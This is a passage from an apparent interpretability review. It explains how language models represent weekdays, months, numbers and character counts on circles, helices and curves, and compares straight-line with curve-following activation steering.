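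For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the five main directions of variation to a circle. They then moved the point for the prompt's day or month to the position of another, and set everything else in that token's activation to its average. They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months. In early layers, the intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month.

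At layer 8 of Mistral, the probe fitted to the task put the new answer's logit 2.58 above the old one's on average. The probe using the plane from the SAE groups, which Engels and colleagues had found without these prompts, gave a lead of 2.01 but transferred better. When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the task-fitted probe left the two answers level, while the SAE probe still gave a lead of 2.32.

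They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. These experiments are good evidence that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but they don't show that the models reach the answer by moving around it.

### One circle or seven directions?

Engels and colleagues originally titled their paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that linearity is separate from one-dimensionality, so a circular feature counts as linear if it adds to other features and scales with intensity. Engels and colleagues agreed in a later version and added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. Their data fit Olah's account, since the strongest direction in each group measured intensity and set the circle's radius. This makes the whole shape closer to a cone, with one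 ray for each day of the week.

It remained unclear whether anything lies between the rays. Olah suggested that if a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes sense to speak of one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" moved the point towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday.

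In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they mean much. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction that separates late from early, and lies outside the plane, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model seems to store the hour along a separate direction.

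When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations still mostly stayed near one day's ray rather than filling the gaps, but they moved inwards. When the sentence favoured neither day, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty. Scaling with intensity would predict this if the intensity is confidence in the day.

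Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as if the model were switching among seven states. Part of this pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names. The team also warns that researchers don't fully understand what such stable regions mean. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

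For the days of the week, the evidence favours seven linear features whose directions lie in one plane. Later neurons can read these features without first decoding the circle. If the seven directions were evenly spaced, a neuron reading along Monday's direction would receive 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. A threshold could then remove the interference, as it did for the pentagon of superposed features. The circle is still useful for showing which days interfere with each other.

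### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the activation for a number a by

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The brackets contain nine values, one for the size of the number and two for each circle. Each column of C is a fixed direction, so the helix is a sum of nine linear features. The curvature comes only from how the features' strengths vary with the number.

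To test the formula, they ran a model called GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix for a, and measured how much the score of the correct answer for a rose. They compared this with using the real activation, its nine main directions of variation, or a polynomial with nine terms:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Main directions | Polynomial |
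|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a · 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix works best for addition and subtraction and is incomplete for multiplication and division. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

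Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, using the same clock algorithm as the small addition networks. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the numbers in 36 + 59 sit at 216 and 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Here too, the extra circles help distinguish nearby answers. For example, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

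In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that neurons build the sum's helix by multiplying sines and cosines, but they couldn't isolate this computation.

### August as the number eight

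According to Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. A model with a circle of months and a way to add angles could instead find the answer by making half a turn from August.

The team used learned linear subspaces to swap intermediate results between prompts. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. For questions about weekdays and hours, the same kind of swap worked at least 40% of the time. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

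A good explanation should also account for the model's mistakes, which are common on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the model answered a month question incorrectly, the swap still recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The addition therefore often works even when the conversion to a month fails, which a single-step account of the circle would not explain.

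Learned subspaces can mislead, as with the parasite features, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues fitted directions for the number circles using only ordinary addition. Edits along these directions also steered the answers to calendar questions, although the edits had to be strong. The model combines its two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer's month or day does not appear at the last token until around layers 22 to 25.

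They also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found counterparts of these neurons among transcoder features. Setting the neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Each neuron writes mainly in the plane of one period, and the outputs within a plane add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that plane's circle. Silencing the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

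This fills part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. Llama's neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two weighted sums. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the month, day or hour with one sum and the number to add with the other, which gives the kind of product that adding angles requires. For ordinary addition, however, all 28 mix the two numbers in both weighted sums, so the explanation fits less neatly. How the model turns a total of 14 into February is also unknown.

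The results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the day's own token, in earlier layers and in different models. A multi-step circuit is clearly the better description of calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. The model does arrange months in a circle, but that arrangement would have suggested the wrong algorithm.

### Counting characters, described twice

The usefulness of a curved representation is clearer in *line breaking*. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens and not characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, a line with room for 50 characters already holds 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

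The first description uses discrete features. Ten features track the number of characters so far, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the count. Other features track the width of earlier lines. A width feature and a count feature together activate an "end of the line is near" feature. That feature and the "say aluminum" feature then activate one that promotes a line break.

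For the second description, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Line widths lie along a similar curve. An attention head compares the two by rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends most to the previous line break when a certain number of characters remain.

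In a simplified version with a single circle, each character corresponds to 2 degrees, and a head outputs the cosine of the angle between the rotated count and the width. A head tuned to 11 remaining characters outputs 0.98 when either 5 or 17 remain. A second head tuned to 5 outputs 1 and 0.91, which separates the two cases. The difference is small because 150 counts share one circle. The extra dimensions of the real curve let it bend more and keep nearby counts further apart.

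Encoding the count along a single direction would not work, because the head's score would then be the count multiplied by the width, which grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line. Yet a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a quantity lies along one direction.

The two accounts are about equally accurate. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features' directions. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. This result supports both accounts because the features' directions trace the same curve.

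Describing the comparison in each head with features takes a table of weights between every count feature and every width feature, while describing it with curves takes one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax". They also used the curve to make a successful prediction. After finding one head that rotates it, they expected to find others with different offsets, because one head alone couldn't produce the curved output they saw. They then found these other heads.

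Unlike the curve, the features led the researchers to the mechanism, after early attempts with probes had failed because they looked for the wrong quantities. The features also cover the choice of the next word, for which nobody has a curve. The final comparison uses the remaining space and the word's length, which lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

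Inserting "@@" into the prose disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 79% without the insertion. Neither description of the count explains this. Gurnee and colleagues checked where the counting heads attend in other kinds of text and found that some attend to "@@", a marker in programmers' lists of code changes, as if a new line had started.

The curve is the better description of the numerical comparison, and features are better for the rest. Both descriptions give a circuit with the same steps, so the curve still explains how the comparison is computed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can capture a curve, either with a small group of directions that together span it or with features that each cover one stretch. The count features are of the second kind. Their labels need to be checked,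 because *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports cases where automatic descriptions of such position features were wrong.

### Steering along a curve

If a model stores values along a curve, adding a fixed vector may be a poor way to move between them. When the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where the signal for any day is weak.

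Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer and moved from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or straight across. At each step, they measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without intervention. Lower totals are better:

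| Route | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Fitted curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |

Along the curve, probability passed from each day to the next, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce the smooth day-to-day change in output. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

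Both routes start and end at the same points, so the curve's advantage is limited to the points in between and doesn't help someone who only wants to replace Monday with Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts but intervened at layer 2, the changes happened in steps instead of smoothly. The smoothness at layer 28 may therefore reflect a gradual change in the scores of the output words, with no meaningful state between two days.

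The case for curved features is stronger when the intermediate values are meaningful. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines a model's predictions for numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions spread too widely by the time they reached 500. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to its original value. In a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained, a straight path between two positions of a car produced blurred or ambiguous images, while the curved path moved the car smoothly up a hill.

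*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) found a better path than the fitted curve by learning one from the activations without labels. Between July and September, the fitted curve bulges out to pass through the average for August. The learned path is shorter, and it kept the outputs closer to natural ones at every step.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved steering consistently outperformed straight-line steering on several broader behaviours. *PersonaManifold* (2026) found that, when changing a model's persona, the benefit of curved steering depends on the pair of personas. Where the activations between two personas lie on a nearly flat surface, the curved and straight paths almost coincide. The ratio of the two paths' lengths indicates beforehand whether the curved path is likely to help.
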